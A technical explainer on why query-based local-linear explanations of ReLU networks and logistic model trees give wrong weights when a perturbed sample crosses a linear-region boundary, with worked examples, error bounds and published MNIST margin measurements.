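# Why local-linear explanations fail when perturbed samples fall in different linear regions of a ReLU network

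## What does a local-linear explanation of a ReLU network try to recover?

A local-linear explanation of a classifier is a list of weights, one per input feature, that describes how the output responds to small changes in a particular input. For an image, the features are pixel values, and a large positive weight means that brightening that pixel pushes the prediction towards the class being explained. For most models the list is only an approximation, because the output curves as the input changes. But a ReLU network, which is built from rectified linear units, is exactly linear in some neighbourhood, possibly very small, of almost any input, if the output is measured before it is converted to a probability. An exact list of weights therefore exists, and a method that claims to find it can be judged right or wrong.

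Anyone with the network's parameters can directly compute the weights of the linear formula that holds around a given input, but someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs has to infer them. The simplest way is to query a few points near the input, assume the same formula holds at all of them, and solve for the weights. This assumption fails when one of those points lies across a boundary where the formula changes.

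### Units, patterns and regions

A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. When z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. A ReLU network stacks hidden layers of these units, and a final layer takes weighted sums of their outputs to produce a score for each class.

A very small network is enough to show most of what goes wrong with local-linear explanations, and it will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

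g = ReLU(x1) + 2·ReLU(x2) − 4·ReLU(x1 − 1)

For positive inputs, the first two units are always on, and the third turns on when x1 passes 1. Below that value, g = x1 + 2·x2, with weights (1, 2). Above it, the third unit contributes −4·x1 + 4, so g = −3·x1 + 2·x2 + 4, with weights (−3, 2). The two formulas agree along the line x1 = 1, so the output doesn't jump there, but raising x1 increases g below the line and decreases it three times as fast above it.

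The activation pattern at a given input is the list of which hidden units are on and which are off. Once the pattern is fixed, each unit outputs either a weighted sum of its inputs or zero. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs, whatever its depth. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) works through an example with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three units each. The first layer computes ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). For inputs with 0 < x < y, those outputs are x, y and 0. The second layer turns them into y − x, y and 0. The final layer adds the first and third and subtracts the second, which leaves −x, so the output doesn't depend on y for these inputs.

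The inputs that share a pattern form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) prove this layer by layer in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. The sum z that enters a first-layer unit is a linear formula in the input, so "this unit is on" is a linear inequality, which cuts the input space in two with a flat boundary. Given the states of the first layer, the sums that enter the second layer are also linear formulas in the input, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. The set of inputs with one pattern is therefore the intersection of finitely many half-spaces, which is always convex. For ReLU units, there is one inequality per hidden unit (*Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, 2019). Because the set is convex, if every corner of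 a box around an input has the same pattern, the whole box does.

There is a wrinkle in the vocabulary. Many papers treat "activation region" (same pattern) and "linear region" (same formula) as one thing, a habit that Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, complain about. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use and declined to recommend any of them. For explanation the formula is what counts, so a linear region here means a set of inputs on which the network computes one and the same linear formula. ("Linear" allows a constant term; a mathematician would say affine.)

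The small network that Stargalla and colleagues use shows the difference between activation regions and linear regions. When x is positive, inputs with 0 < y < x and inputs with y < 0 have different activation patterns, but the network outputs −y for both. A query that crosses y = 0 there flips several units without affecting an estimate of the weights. However, Hanin and Rolnick prove that for generic parameter values most activation regions have their own gradient, so in practice a change of pattern usually changes the formula. They also point out that linear regions, unlike activation regions, need not be convex.

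Piecewise-linear models divide the input space into regions and compute the class scores with a single linear formula within each region. ReLU networks and logistic model trees are two families of such models. A logistic model tree uses a series of threshold tests to assign an input to a leaf, then applies that leaf's logistic regression. What follows applies to both families.

### Why probabilities hide the formula and log-odds show it

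Classifiers usually report probabilities, which the network computes by passing its class scores through the softmax function. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. In the running example, if class A has score g and class B has score 0, the probability of A is e^g / (e^g + 1).

The input to explain is (0.95, 0.5) throughout. At this input, g = 0.95 + 1 = 1.95, and the probability of class A is about 0.875.

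Softmax makes the class probabilities nonlinear even within a single linear region. With two classes, the slope of the probability p with respect to each feature is that feature's weight multiplied by p(1 − p), which varies with the input. At (0.95, 0.5) the two slopes are about 0.11 and 0.22. At (0.2, 0.1), in the same linear region, they are about 0.24 and 0.48. An analyst comparing these slopes might conclude that the features matter twice as much at the second input, but the slopes are larger there only because the prediction is less confident. With three or more classes, the ratios between the slopes can also change, because the slope of one class's probability combines the differences between its weights and those of each other class, in proportions that depend on the current probabilities.

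Taking a ratio undoes the damage. Write W_c for the vector of weights in the score of class c and b_c for its constant. The probabilities y_c and y_c' of two classes have the same denominator, so it cancels when one divides them, and the logarithm removes the exponentials:

ln(y_c / y_c') = (W_c − W_c')·x + (b_c − b_c') = D·x + B

The left side is the log-odds of class c against class c', and anyone who can see the probabilities can calculate it. The right side is linear in the input within one linear region. In the running example, the log-odds of A against B is g.

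*Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) calls the pair (D, B) the core parameters of the region for those two classes. The part that matters for explanation is D, the gradient of the log-odds at the input, or the local slope for short. At (0.95, 0.5), the core parameters are D = (1, 2) and B = 0, which any correct method must return.

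The target is a difference between two classes rather than W_c, the weights for class c alone, because the outputs don't determine W_c. Adding the same linear function of the input to every class score changes W_c but not the differences between classes or the softmax probabilities, so no number of queries could tell the original network from the altered one.

With more than two classes, there is one D for each rival, but a user who asks "why a coat?" probably wants a single list. For C classes, Cong and colleagues define the decision features D_c as the average of D over the C − 1 rivals of class c, which equals W_c minus the average of the rivals' weight vectors. With two classes, D_c is just D.

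A positive weight in D_c means that a feature supports class c over the other classes on average, so Cong and colleagues overstate it when they describe such a feature as supporting c over any other class. A feature whose weight is +3 against one rival and −1 against another has an average weight of +1, yet increasing that feature favours the second rival over c. The individual D vectors are safer to use when confusion with one particular class matters. The computational problem is the same either way, because D_c is the average of those vectors.

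Cong and colleagues also object that gradient-based explanations can give different weights to two inputs in the same region, even though the same linear classifier handles both. The objection is fair for gradients of probabilities, as the slopes above show. It doesn't apply to the gradient of the log-odds, which equals D everywhere in the region, and they rely on that fact themselves when they adapt a gradient estimator for their experiments.

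### Working from outputs alone

If the parameters are available, one can compute D directly by running the input through the network, noting which units are on, and multiplying out the weight matrices with the inactive units set to zero. Chu and colleagues' OpenBox method uses this procedure to give the exact linear classifier for any input, together with the inequalities that bound its region.

Cong and colleagues, several of whom had worked on OpenBox, studied the harder case of a model hidden behind a cloud service and published the result in 2020 at ICDE, a data-engineering conference. Companies that sell predictions this way tend to keep both the model and its training data secret. A customer sends an input through an application programming interface (API) and receives the class probabilities. The API doesn't return gradients or activation patterns, so the customer can't see which region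 an input belongs to. The setup assumes that the model is piecewise linear and that the service returns probabilities, since the customer couldn't compute log-odds from a label alone.

Before presenting their own solution they describe what they call a naive method. It follows almost automatically from the log-odds equation. For an input with d features, D has d unknown entries and B is one more, which makes d + 1 unknowns. Each query supplies one equation, because the customer knows the input and can calculate the log-odds. The steps are:

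1. Query the input itself, which gives the first equation.
2. Draw d neighbours independently and uniformly from a hypercube centred on the input. The hypercube contains every point that differs from the input by at most h in each feature, and h is the perturbation distance.
3. Query each neighbour and convert its probabilities to log-odds.
4. Write down the d + 1 equations as though all the points had the same D and B, and solve them.
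5. Repeat the solving for each rival class, and average the resulting D vectors if one wants D_c.

The naive method needs a modest number of queries. One network in the experiments classifies 28-by-28-pixel images into ten classes, so d is 784. The method queries the network on the original image and 784 neighbours, then solves a system of 785 equations for each of the nine other classes. The same 785 queries serve all nine systems, because each response contains the probabilities of all ten classes.

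In the running example d is 2, so two neighbours are enough. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest boundary of its linear region. For (0.95, 0.5) the nearest boundary is the line x1 = 1, and the margin is 0.05. (It comes to the same figure whether one measures straight-line distance or the largest change in a single feature, because the boundary is perpendicular to the x1 axis.) Set h to 0.04, then, and every possible neighbour stays below x1 = 1. Suppose the draw produces these two:

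| Point | Probability of class A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.50), the input | 0.8754 | 1.95 |
| (0.92, 0.53) | 0.8787 | 1.98 |
| (0.98, 0.52) | 0.8829 | 2.02 |

Write D1 and D2 for the two entries of D. Subtracting the first equation from the other two removes B and leaves

−0.03·D1 + 0.03·D2 = 0.03
0.03·D1 + 0.02·D2 = 0.07

The first line gives D2 = D1 + 1. Substituting that into the second gives D1 = 1, so D2 = 2 and B = 1.95 − 0.95 − 1 = 0. These are the true core parameters, with no error beyond the rounding of the probabilities.

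That exactness comes from the points sharing a linear formula, so the neighbours don't have to be close to the input. The points (0.25, 1.5) and (0.75, 0.1) lie much further away, with log-odds of 3.25 and 0.95, and they also give D = (1, 2) and B = 0. On a curved function, by contrast, a slope estimated from nearby points gets steadily worse as the points move apart. Cong and colleagues call the case where all the points share a linear region the ideal case. The only reason to keep h small is that the customer can't see where the region ends, and a smaller hypercube is less likely to include a crossing sample, meaning a neighbour in a different linear region from the input.

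### A unique solution is not a correct one

A system of d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns may not have a unique solution if some of the equations are redundant. Cong and colleagues show in their Lemma 1 that this almost never happens here. The coefficients form a square matrix with one row per queried point. Each row is a 1 (the coefficient of B) followed by the point's coordinates. The equations have exactly one solution when no row is a weighted combination of the others.

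Suppose the last row were such a combination. Every row begins with a 1, so the weights must add up to 1. The last point would then lie on the flat surface through the other d points, which has dimension at most d − 1. In two dimensions this surface is a line through two points, and in three dimensions it is a plane through three. But the last point is drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional hypercube, and a flat surface takes up none of the hypercube's volume, so the probability of landing on it is zero. The matrix therefore has full rank with probability 1. For the three points in the table, the matrix has full rank because they don't lie on one line.

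The lemma is correct, but it guarantees only that the equations have one solution, not that the solution describes the network. The matrix contains only the coordinates of the queried points. The network's outputs are on the other side of the equations, so changing them doesn't affect whether a unique solution exists. For example, replacing the last log-odds in the table, 2.02, with an arbitrary 5 gives D = (60.6, 61.6) and B = −86.42. These values reproduce all three log-odds perfectly, but they are absurd as a description of the network.

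A customer with only an API can't use the fit to tell whether the naive method's weights are wrong. The method uses every equation to find the unknowns, so the solution always fits exactly. If a perturbed sample falls in a different linear region, its log-odds come from the wrong formula, but the solver still returns a unique set of weights. Ordinary regression has more data points than unknowns, so a poor fit is a sign that the linear model is wrong. OpenAPI, the method that Cong and colleagues propose, starts by adding one more equation.

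## What happens to the answer when one sample crosses a region boundary?

Without that extra equation, a single sample from another region is enough to make the answer wrong. Cong and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if at least one sampled neighbour has core parameters different from the input's, then for at least one pair of classes the naive method returns the input's core parameters with probability 0. For an image with 784 pixels, 783 neighbours from the right region can't compensate for one from the wrong region, because the solution has to fit every sample exactly instead of averaging over them.

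### Why the answer is almost surely wrong

Let (D, B) be the core parameters at the input, and let z be a crossing sample whose own region has core parameters (D′, B′). The log-odds at z equal D′·z + B′. If the method had returned (D, B), that solution would have to satisfy the equation for z as well, so D·z + B would equal the same log-odds. Subtracting one expression from the other gives

(D′ − D)·z + (B′ − B) = 0

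If D′ = D, then B′ must differ from B, and no z satisfies the equation. If D′ ≠ D, the points that satisfy it form a flat surface, and as in Lemma 1, a uniform draw from the hypercube lands on such a surface with probability 0. Cong and colleagues do not mention that D′ and B′ depend on where z falls. The result still holds because the models in question have finitely many regions, and finitely many flat surfaces have zero total volume.

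In the running example, D′ − D is (−4, 0) and B′ − B is 4, so the equation becomes −4·z1 + 4 = 0. The surface is the boundary x1 = 1 itself, so a sample that has crossed it can't lie on it. In a larger network, a sample could also lie deep inside a more distant region where later changes of slope happen to bring the output back to the value of the original formula.

The theorem covers only "at least one pair" because crossing a boundary can leave the log-odds formula for some pairs of classes unchanged. Suppose a hidden unit in the last layer feeds only into the score for "shirt". When it turns on, the formula for the log-odds of coat against shirt changes, but the formula for coat against boot doesn't. Still, if any pair changes, at least one of the pairs used to explain a coat prediction must change too, because the D vector for any two rivals is the difference between two D vectors that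 involve coat. The average D_c can occasionally stay the same, if a unit changes two rivals' scores by equal and opposite amounts and the two errors cancel.

The system includes the input's own equation, which determines the intercept B once D is known. A correct D therefore gives a correct B, so if the pair (D, B) is wrong, D must be wrong.

Under Theorem 1, an answer with any error is wrong, whether the error is one part in a billion or 40. Cong and colleagues say that the naive method can be "arbitrarily bad" when a sample crosses a region boundary, but neither the theorem nor its proof gives the size of the error.

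### The size of the error

The size takes only a little algebra. Write u_i for the offset of neighbour i from the input, and stack the offsets as the rows of a square matrix U. Let e_i be the departure of neighbour i, meaning its log-odds minus the value that the input's own formula would give at that point. A neighbour in the same linear region has a departure of zero. Subtracting the input's equation from each of the others removes B, and the solution D* then satisfies

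U·D* = U·D + e

Multiplying by the inverse of U gives the error:

D* − D = U⁻¹e

The departures come from the network, and the inverse matrix depends only on where the samples lie. Either can make the error large.

Derivative-free optimisation, where people tune a system by trying settings and observing results, uses the same calculation. Marchetti and Bonvin (2025), in *Interpolation-Based Gradient-Error Bounds for Use in Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Functions*, call the solution of these linear equations the simplex gradient. They split its error into a part due to curvature and a part due to measurement noise. The noise part is the inverse offset matrix (transposed, because they store offsets as columns) times the noise in the readings. A sample that crosses a region boundary acts like noise in one reading when all the other readings are exact.

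How bad the reading is depends on how the model behaves at the boundary. As *LIPEx* (2023), a paper on a method for explaining classifiers, notes, any ReLU network is a continuous function. The formulas on the two sides of a boundary therefore agree on the boundary itself. Their difference is a linear function that vanishes there, so away from the boundary it grows in proportion to distance:

departure = change of slope × overshoot

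The overshoot is the sample's distance past the boundary, and the change of slope is how much the network's slope changes there, measured at right angles to the boundary. In the running example, the change of slope is −4 and the overshoot is x1 − 1. When a sample crosses several boundaries, each contributes a term equal to its change of slope times its overshoot, and these terms may add up or partly cancel.

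When exactly one sample crosses, the error has a simple geometric form. The other equations still hold for the true D, so the error must be perpendicular to every offset that didn't cross, and its length is

|departure| ÷ (distance from the crossing offset to the flat surface spanned by the other offsets)

With two features, that surface is the line through the input and the other sample. The direction of the error therefore depends on where the samples that did not cross the boundary fell, not on which features the boundary involves.

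### Two unlucky draws

Take the input (0.95, 0.5) again, with D = (1, 2), and let h be 0.1, so that neighbours can pass the boundary at x1 = 1. Suppose the offsets are (0.10, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.08). The first neighbour is (1.05, 0.52), which overshoots by 0.05. The input's formula would give 2.09 there, but the log-odds are 1.89, a departure of −0.20. The second neighbour, (0.97, 0.58), stays in the region and has log-odds of 2.13. Subtracting the input's 1.95 from each leaves

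0.10·D1 + 0.02·D2 = −0.06
0.02·D1 + 0.08·D2 = 0.18

The solution is about (−1.11, 2.53), with B about 1.74.

The first weight has the wrong sign, so an analyst would report that raising x1 counts against class A, when at this input it counts in favour. The second weight is also wrong, by about 26%, even though the weight of x2 is 2 on both sides of the boundary and only the weight of x1 changes there. This happens because the solution also has to fit the second neighbour, whose x1 rose a little too. The crossing sample lowers the fitted weight of x1, so the fitted weight of x2 has to rise to compensate.

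With 784 features, the same compensation means that one sample crossing a boundary can change nearly all the weights, even if the boundary depends on only a few pixels. On a heatmap, this would look like a faint random texture over the image, with nothing to distinguish the pixels that determine the boundary.

Now keep the first neighbour and move the second to an offset of (0.04, 0.01), so that it lands at (0.99, 0.51), still inside the region. The departure of the first neighbour is −0.20 as before, and that of the second is zero. The equations become

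0.10·D1 + 0.02·D2 = −0.06
0.04·D1 + 0.01·D2 = 0.06

and the solution is (−9, 42). The network is the same and so is the overshoot, but the error is now about 19 times as long. The two offsets point in almost the same direction, less than 3 degrees apart, so the crossing offset lies only about 0.005 from the line along the other. Dividing 0.20 by that distance gives an error of about 41.

These nearly parallel offsets would be harmless if neither sample had crossed a region boundary. If both offsets were shrunk to 0.4 times their size, the first neighbour would stop at x1 = 0.99 and the method would return (1, 2), up to rounding error. The offsets make the system ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes on the right-hand side produce large changes in the solution, so they amplify the error that the crossing causes.

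### How often the geometry is bad

For a fixed network, input and h large enough for a sample to cross a region boundary, the error has no upper limit, because the sampled offsets can be arbitrarily close to parallel.

Random matrix theory gives an idea of how often that happens. The smallest singular value of a matrix is the smallest factor by which it stretches any vector, and its reciprocal is the largest factor by which the inverse can stretch one. Rudelson and Vershynin (2008), in *The least singular value of a random square matrix is O(n^{-1/2})*, show that this value is typically of order 1/√d for a d-by-d matrix of independent entries with mean zero and unit variance. The result covers bounded entries, such as the naive method's offsets, which are uniform between −h and h and have a standard deviation of h/√3. The largest possible amplification is therefore typically of order √(3d)/h,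 which for 784 features is 48/h, up to a constant factor.

That is the worst case over all patterns of departures, and a single crossing sample usually causes a smaller error. That sample is typically about 0.6h from the surface spanned by the other 783 offsets, whatever the number of features. So one crossing tends to produce an error of roughly the change of slope times the overshoot, divided by 0.6h. If the overshoot is a sizable fraction of h, the error is still about as large as the change of slope.

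The trouble comes from occasional very large amplifications. *The smallest singular value of random combinatorial matrices* (2020) cites a result by Edelman and Szarek that, for matrices with Gaussian entries, the chance of the smallest singular value falling below ε/√d is about ε. An amplification of at least √d × 10 therefore occurs in roughly one draw in ten, and one of at least √d × 100 in roughly one draw in a hundred. Offsets from a hypercube aren't Gaussian, but *Least singular value and condition number of a square random matrix* (2020) proves a bound that covers them. For square matrices with independent, identically distributed rows, the chance of a smallest singular value below ε is at least proportional to ε when ε is small. A tail this heavy makes the average amplification infinite. In the running example, the average length of the error over repeated draws is also infinite for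 any h above 0.05, because uniform sampling doesn't prevent small angles between the offsets.

Because the matrix U contains only the offsets, the customer can compute its smallest singular value before sending any queries and redraw the offsets if the value is too small. Marchetti and Bonvin similarly constrain where the next trial may go by limiting the estimated gradient error. A good choice of U keeps the amplification moderate, but it does not remove the sample's departure from the local linear function.

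### Steps along one axis at a time

The best-conditioned choice is to change one feature at a time by the same amount h. Then U is h times the identity matrix, and each weight is a difference in log-odds divided by h. This takes d + 1 queries, the same number as the naive method.

At h = 0.1, raising x1 moves the running example across a region boundary to (1.05, 0.5), where the log-odds fall from 1.95 to 1.85. The estimated weight for x1 is therefore (1.85 − 1.95)/0.1 = −1. Raising x2 crosses no boundary and gives a weight of exactly 2. In the resulting answer, (−1, 2), the first weight still has the wrong sign, but the error no longer affects the second.

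One can also step in both directions and divide the difference by 2h. ZOO, a query-based gradient estimation method that Cong and colleagues adapted as a baseline, uses these symmetric differences and requires 2d queries. The log-odds are 1.85 at both x1 = 1.05 and x1 = 0.85, so the weight is 0. An analyst would conclude that x1 doesn't matter, although the log-odds rise with slope 1 on one side of the boundary and fall with slope 3 on the other.

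In a continuous network, the slope estimated from a step along an axis equals the average of the true slopes along that step, weighted by length. Half of the one-sided step has slope 1 and half has slope −3, so its estimate is −1. The symmetric step is 0.2 long in total, with three quarters at slope 1 and the rest at slope −3, so its estimate is 0. Both estimates are wrong for the input's own region, but they must lie between −3 and 1 because an average can't fall outside the range of the values averaged. Estimates from random offsets can fall outside the range of the true slopes, as (−9, 42) shows. This seems a good reason to prefer axis steps when a crossing can't be ruled out.

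### When a smaller step helps

For a fixed input, shrinking h works, and works completely. Keep the directions of the first draw and change only the scale:

| Largest change in a feature | Overshoot of the first neighbour | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | (−2.16, 2.79) |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | (−1.11, 2.53) |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | (0.30, 2.18) |
| 0.05 | 0 | (1, 2) |

The error falls continuously as the neighbour retreats towards the boundary, and it is exactly zero from there on.

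But suppose the input is also closer to the boundary, at (0.995, 0.5), where the margin is 0.005, and the offsets shrink tenfold to (0.010, 0.002) and (0.002, 0.008). The overshoot is then 0.005. The departure is −0.02, a tenth of what it was, but the inverse matrix is ten times as large, so the two factors cancel and the answer is again (−1.11, 2.53). The error depends on the ratio of h to the margin, so a step of a millionth produces errors as large as a step of a tenth if the input is correspondingly close to a boundary.

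If the function is smooth instead, shrinking the triangle of samples reduces the error in the estimated gradient. One of Marchetti and Bonvin's examples is f = u1² + 6·u2, with samples at (0, 2/3), (−1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). The function equals 4 at all three points, so the estimated gradient is (0, 0), although the true gradient at the first point is (0, 6). The error comes from the function's curvature and is amplified by the triangle's poor shape. Shrinking the triangle tenfold around its first point reduces the error from 6 to 0.6, because a smooth function's departures from linearity shrink with the square of the distance, which is faster than the inverse matrix grows.

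The general bound for smooth functions, which Marchetti and Bonvin take from earlier work, makes the same point:

error ≤ ‖Û⁻¹‖ · √d · (L/2) · Δ

Δ is the length of the longest offset, and Û is U divided by Δ, so it records the shape of the sample and ignores its size. ‖Û⁻¹‖ is the largest stretch that the inverse of Û can produce. L limits how fast the gradient can change from point to point, and at a ReLU boundary no finite L exists, because the gradient changes by a fixed amount over no distance at all. (*Using Simplex Gradients of Nonsmooth Functions in Direct Search Methods*, from 2006, analyses simplex gradients without assuming continuous derivatives.) For a continuous piecewise-linear function one can use G instead, the largest difference between D and any slope vector that the straight paths to the samples pass through. Each departure is then at most G times the length of its offset,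 and the same steps lead to

error ≤ ‖Û⁻¹‖ · √d · G

The factor Δ has gone, so the bound doesn't improve as the samples close in, unless they stop crossing and G becomes zero.

An input that isn't on a region boundary can still have perturbed samples that cross one, as a step of 0.1 from (0.95, 0.5) does. *LIPEx* makes the common argument that the points where a ReLU network has no derivative take up no volume, so most real texts shouldn't sit on one, and many small perturbations of a text should therefore share a single linear function. The first step is correct, but the conclusion holds only for inputs whose margins exceed the perturbations, which is a much stronger condition than not lying exactly on a boundary. The naive method also requires all the perturbations to share one linear function, not just many of them.

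### Models that jump

Continuity has limited the error so far, but not every piecewise-linear model is continuous. Cong and colleagues train the leaves of their logistic model trees separately, so the formulas of two neighbouring leaves need not agree at the threshold between them, and the log-odds can jump there.

We can turn the running example into a tree with one test, x1 < 1. Below the threshold, the log-odds are still x1 + 2·x2. Above it, they are −3·x1 + 2·x2 + 5, with a constant of 5 in place of 4. The slopes haven't changed, but the log-odds now jump up by 1 at the threshold. At (0.95, 0.5) with h = 0.1, the one-sided difference for x1 is (2.85 − 1.95)/0.1 = 9. The true slopes are 1 and −3, so even a step along one axis now gives an estimate outside their range. With the random offsets (0.10, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.08), the answer is about (9.42, −0.11), and this time the sign of x2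 is wrong.

Shrinking h and the margin together now makes things worse. At (0.995, 0.5) with h = 0.01, the one-sided difference is 99. Another factor of ten gives 999. The jump contributes a fixed amount to the departure, and the method divides it by an ever smaller step, so a crossing adds an error of order jump/h. The three kinds of behaviour line up like this, for samples of a fixed shape:

| Near the input, the log-odds | Departure | Error in the weights |
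|---|---|---|
| Curve smoothly | proportional to h² | proportional to h |
| Bend at a boundary, with margin proportional to h | proportional to h | independent of h |
| Jump at a boundary, with margin proportional to h | roughly constant | proportional to 1/h |

Fixed-size measurement noise behaves like the jump, except that it affects every sample and shrinking h below the margin doesn't remove it.

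### When no list of weights fits

A better solver can avoid the answer (−9, 42) using the same readings. But once the changes under study are larger than the margin, no single list of weights can predict them all.

A recent preprint by Li, Zhou and Yan (2026), *Branch Geometry and Finite-Radius Sensitivity of Hard-ReLU Training*, formalizes this effect for a different problem, in which a model's initial parameters vary rather than its inputs. They start training from two nearby points on opposite sides of a base point, run the same number of gradient-descent steps from each, and divide the difference in final loss by the distance between the starting points. This is a symmetric difference in which each evaluation is a training run instead of a model query. A small change in the starting point can make a ReLU unit turn on one training step later, which changes the end result by an amount proportional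 to the step size. The distance between the starting points is also proportional to the step size, so the effect remains after the division, however small the steps become. The same scaling applies to a ReLU network when h and the margin shrink together.

Proposition 49 of Li and colleagues concerns a simple loss with two parameters and three directions of change: along the first parameter, along the second, and along a mixture of one third of the first with about 0.94 of the second. In the limit of small steps, the responses are about −0.038, 0 and −0.051. Any single list of weights must predict the third response as the same mixture of its predictions for the other two, but mixing the true values gives only −0.013. The mismatch arises because a switching boundary separates the two starts along the first direction but not the two along the mixed direction. For any choice of weights, at least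 one prediction is off by about 0.0168 or more. Li and colleagues disclose that AI tools helped formulate and check their proofs, but once the three responses are known, this error bound needs only the triangle inequality.

The proposition's argument also applies to explanations of inputs, although the proposition doesn't cover them directly. In the running example, take symmetric differences at h = 0.1 in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 1). The first crosses the boundary and gives 0. The second gives 2. The third just reaches the boundary and gives 2.5. A list of weights (w1, w2) predicts w1, w2 and 0.5·w1 + w2 for these differences. If the first two predictions are right, the third is 2, which is off by 0.5. The weights (0.2, 2.2) make the largest error as small as possible, and they are off by 0.2 in all three directions. The true local slope (1, 2) is off by 1 in the first direction.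 It is still the correct answer for the naive method, which is meant to find the derivative at the input, but it doesn't predict the effect of a change that crosses the boundary. At h = 0.05 none of the steps crosses, and (1, 2) predicts all three differences exactly.

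## How close are region boundaries to real inputs, and how often do samples cross them?

The nearest boundary in the running example is 0.05 from the input, so a step of 0.04 stays in the same region, but a step of 0.1 may cross into another. A real network has hundreds or even millions of hidden units, and any of them can create a boundary near an image. Anyone with the network's parameters can calculate the exact distance to the nearest boundary.

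### Computing the margin

Let z be the sum that enters one hidden unit, which researchers call its pre-activation. The unit switches on or off where z = 0. While the activation pattern stays the same, z is a linear formula in the input, so an offset v changes it by ∇z·v, where ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to the input. The shortest move that brings z to zero runs straight along the gradient and has length |z| / ‖∇z‖, where ‖∇z‖ is the Euclidean length of the gradient. The margin belongs to whichever unit is closest to switching:

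margin = smallest value of |z| / ‖∇z‖ over all hidden units

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, prove that this is the exact distance to the nearest change of activation pattern. The formula treats every boundary as flat, although the boundary of a deeper unit bends where it meets the boundary of an earlier one. The bends do no harm because they occur only at the edge of the input's activation region or beyond it. (A change of pattern occasionally leaves the weights unchanged, so the distance to a real change of formula can be longer.)

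At (0.95, 0.5), the pre-activations of the three units are 0.95, 0.5 and −0.05. All three gradients have length 1, so the margin is 0.05, as before.

The right distance measure depends on how the samples are perturbed, so it isn't always Euclidean. Inside a hypercube, every feature can change by h at once, so z can change by as much as h times the sum of the absolute entries of ∇z. The hypercube margin is therefore |z| divided by that sum. A step of size h along one axis changes z by at most h times the largest absolute entry, so the margin for axis steps is |z| divided by that entry. The margin for axis steps is called the ℓ1 margin, after the norm that adds up the absolute changes in all features. Lee and colleagues credit the general rule, which also covers other norms, to concurrent work by Croce and colleagues.

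Suppose the third unit in the running example had the pre-activation x1 + x2 − 1.5, so that its boundary ran diagonally. At (0.95, 0.5) the pre-activation would still be −0.05, but the gradient would be (1, 1). A step along either axis would reach the boundary after 0.05, the straight-line distance would be about 0.035, and the hypercube would touch the boundary at h = 0.025. These gaps widen with more features. For a gradient with equal entries for all 784 pixels, the Euclidean margin is 28 times the hypercube margin, and the ℓ1 margin is 28 times the Euclidean margin.

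The formula uses the gradient of every hidden unit. Lee and colleagues compute these gradients by fixing each unit in the state it has at the input, which makes the whole network linear. They run this network on a vector of zeros and then, for each feature, on a vector with a 1 for that feature and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the first result from each of the others gives the gradients, so 784 pixels take 785 passes. This is the axis-step method applied to a network whose units can't switch, so even a step of 1 crosses no region boundary. A customer who can only query the network through an API can't fix the units this way.

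### What random weights predict

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, calculate how densely boundaries fill the input space when the weights and biases are random, as they are before training. Density here means the total boundary area in a part of the space divided by that part's volume. Their main theorem gives the average density as a sum over hidden units. Each unit contributes the length of its gradient multiplied by the probability density of its bias at the value that would put the unit's boundary on the input. Units that can't affect the output contribute nothing. If the gradients and the bias densities stay bounded, the density of boundaries is at most proportional to the number of hidden units.

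Because the area of the boundaries grows no faster than N, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least some constant divided by N. The points within a small distance ε of a boundary form a thin layer around it, and the volume of this layer is roughly proportional to ε times the area. When ε is a small constant divided by N, the layer fills only a small part of the space, so most inputs are further than ε from any boundary.

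The constant in the theorem is unspecified and can be very small. It shrinks as the biases become more concentrated, and in the experiments the biases start with a standard deviation of only 0.001. The theorem also averages over random networks and uniformly distributed inputs, whereas an explanation concerns one trained network and a real image.

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, to test accuracies between 95% and 98%. They computed the distance to the nearest boundary for 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance at each pixel as the training data, and averaged over 12 runs. Throughout training, the average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of hidden units. For a network with 192 hidden units, that is about 0.002 to 0.008. Points drawn from the real training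 or test images gave similar results.

Hanin and Rolnick found that, before training, a line through the origin and a training image passed through about as many regions as the network had neurons. After training, the number stayed within a small factor of that. This is far from the exponential growth with depth that is possible in theory, since each layer can cut up the regions made by the previous one.

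However, individual distances can be far from the average. In one network with four layers of 16 units, they varied by many orders of magnitude from point to point, and training hardly changed their distribution.

### Margins of real test images

Lee and colleagues computed the margin, the Euclidean distance to the nearest region boundary, for all 10,000 MNIST test images on a network with four hidden layers of 300 units and 98% accuracy. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the median margin was 0.0006. A quarter of the images had margins of about 0.0003 or less, and the largest margin was 0.0091. One grey level in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so half the images lay within a sixth of a grey level of a boundary.

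The two sets of measurements agree well. For 1,200 hidden units, and assuming the same pixel scale, Hanin and Rolnick's range would be about 0.0003 to 0.00125, which includes the median of 0.0006.

The ℓ1 margins were larger, with a median of 0.0053, because reaching most boundaries by changing a single pixel takes a much larger change. The ratio of the medians is about 9, compared with 28 if all gradient entries were equal, which suggests that the nearest boundaries depend on some pixels much more than others. Images with a large margin in one norm nearly always had a large margin in the other (rank correlation of at least 0.98).

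The 10,000 images also occupied 10,000 different linear regions, so the exact explanation of one test image applied to no other, however similar the two looked. Cong and colleagues want explanations to be consistent within a region, but in this network that requirement would not have applied to any pair of test images.

### From margins to crossing rates

The rates in this part are estimates derived from the published margins, not measurements.

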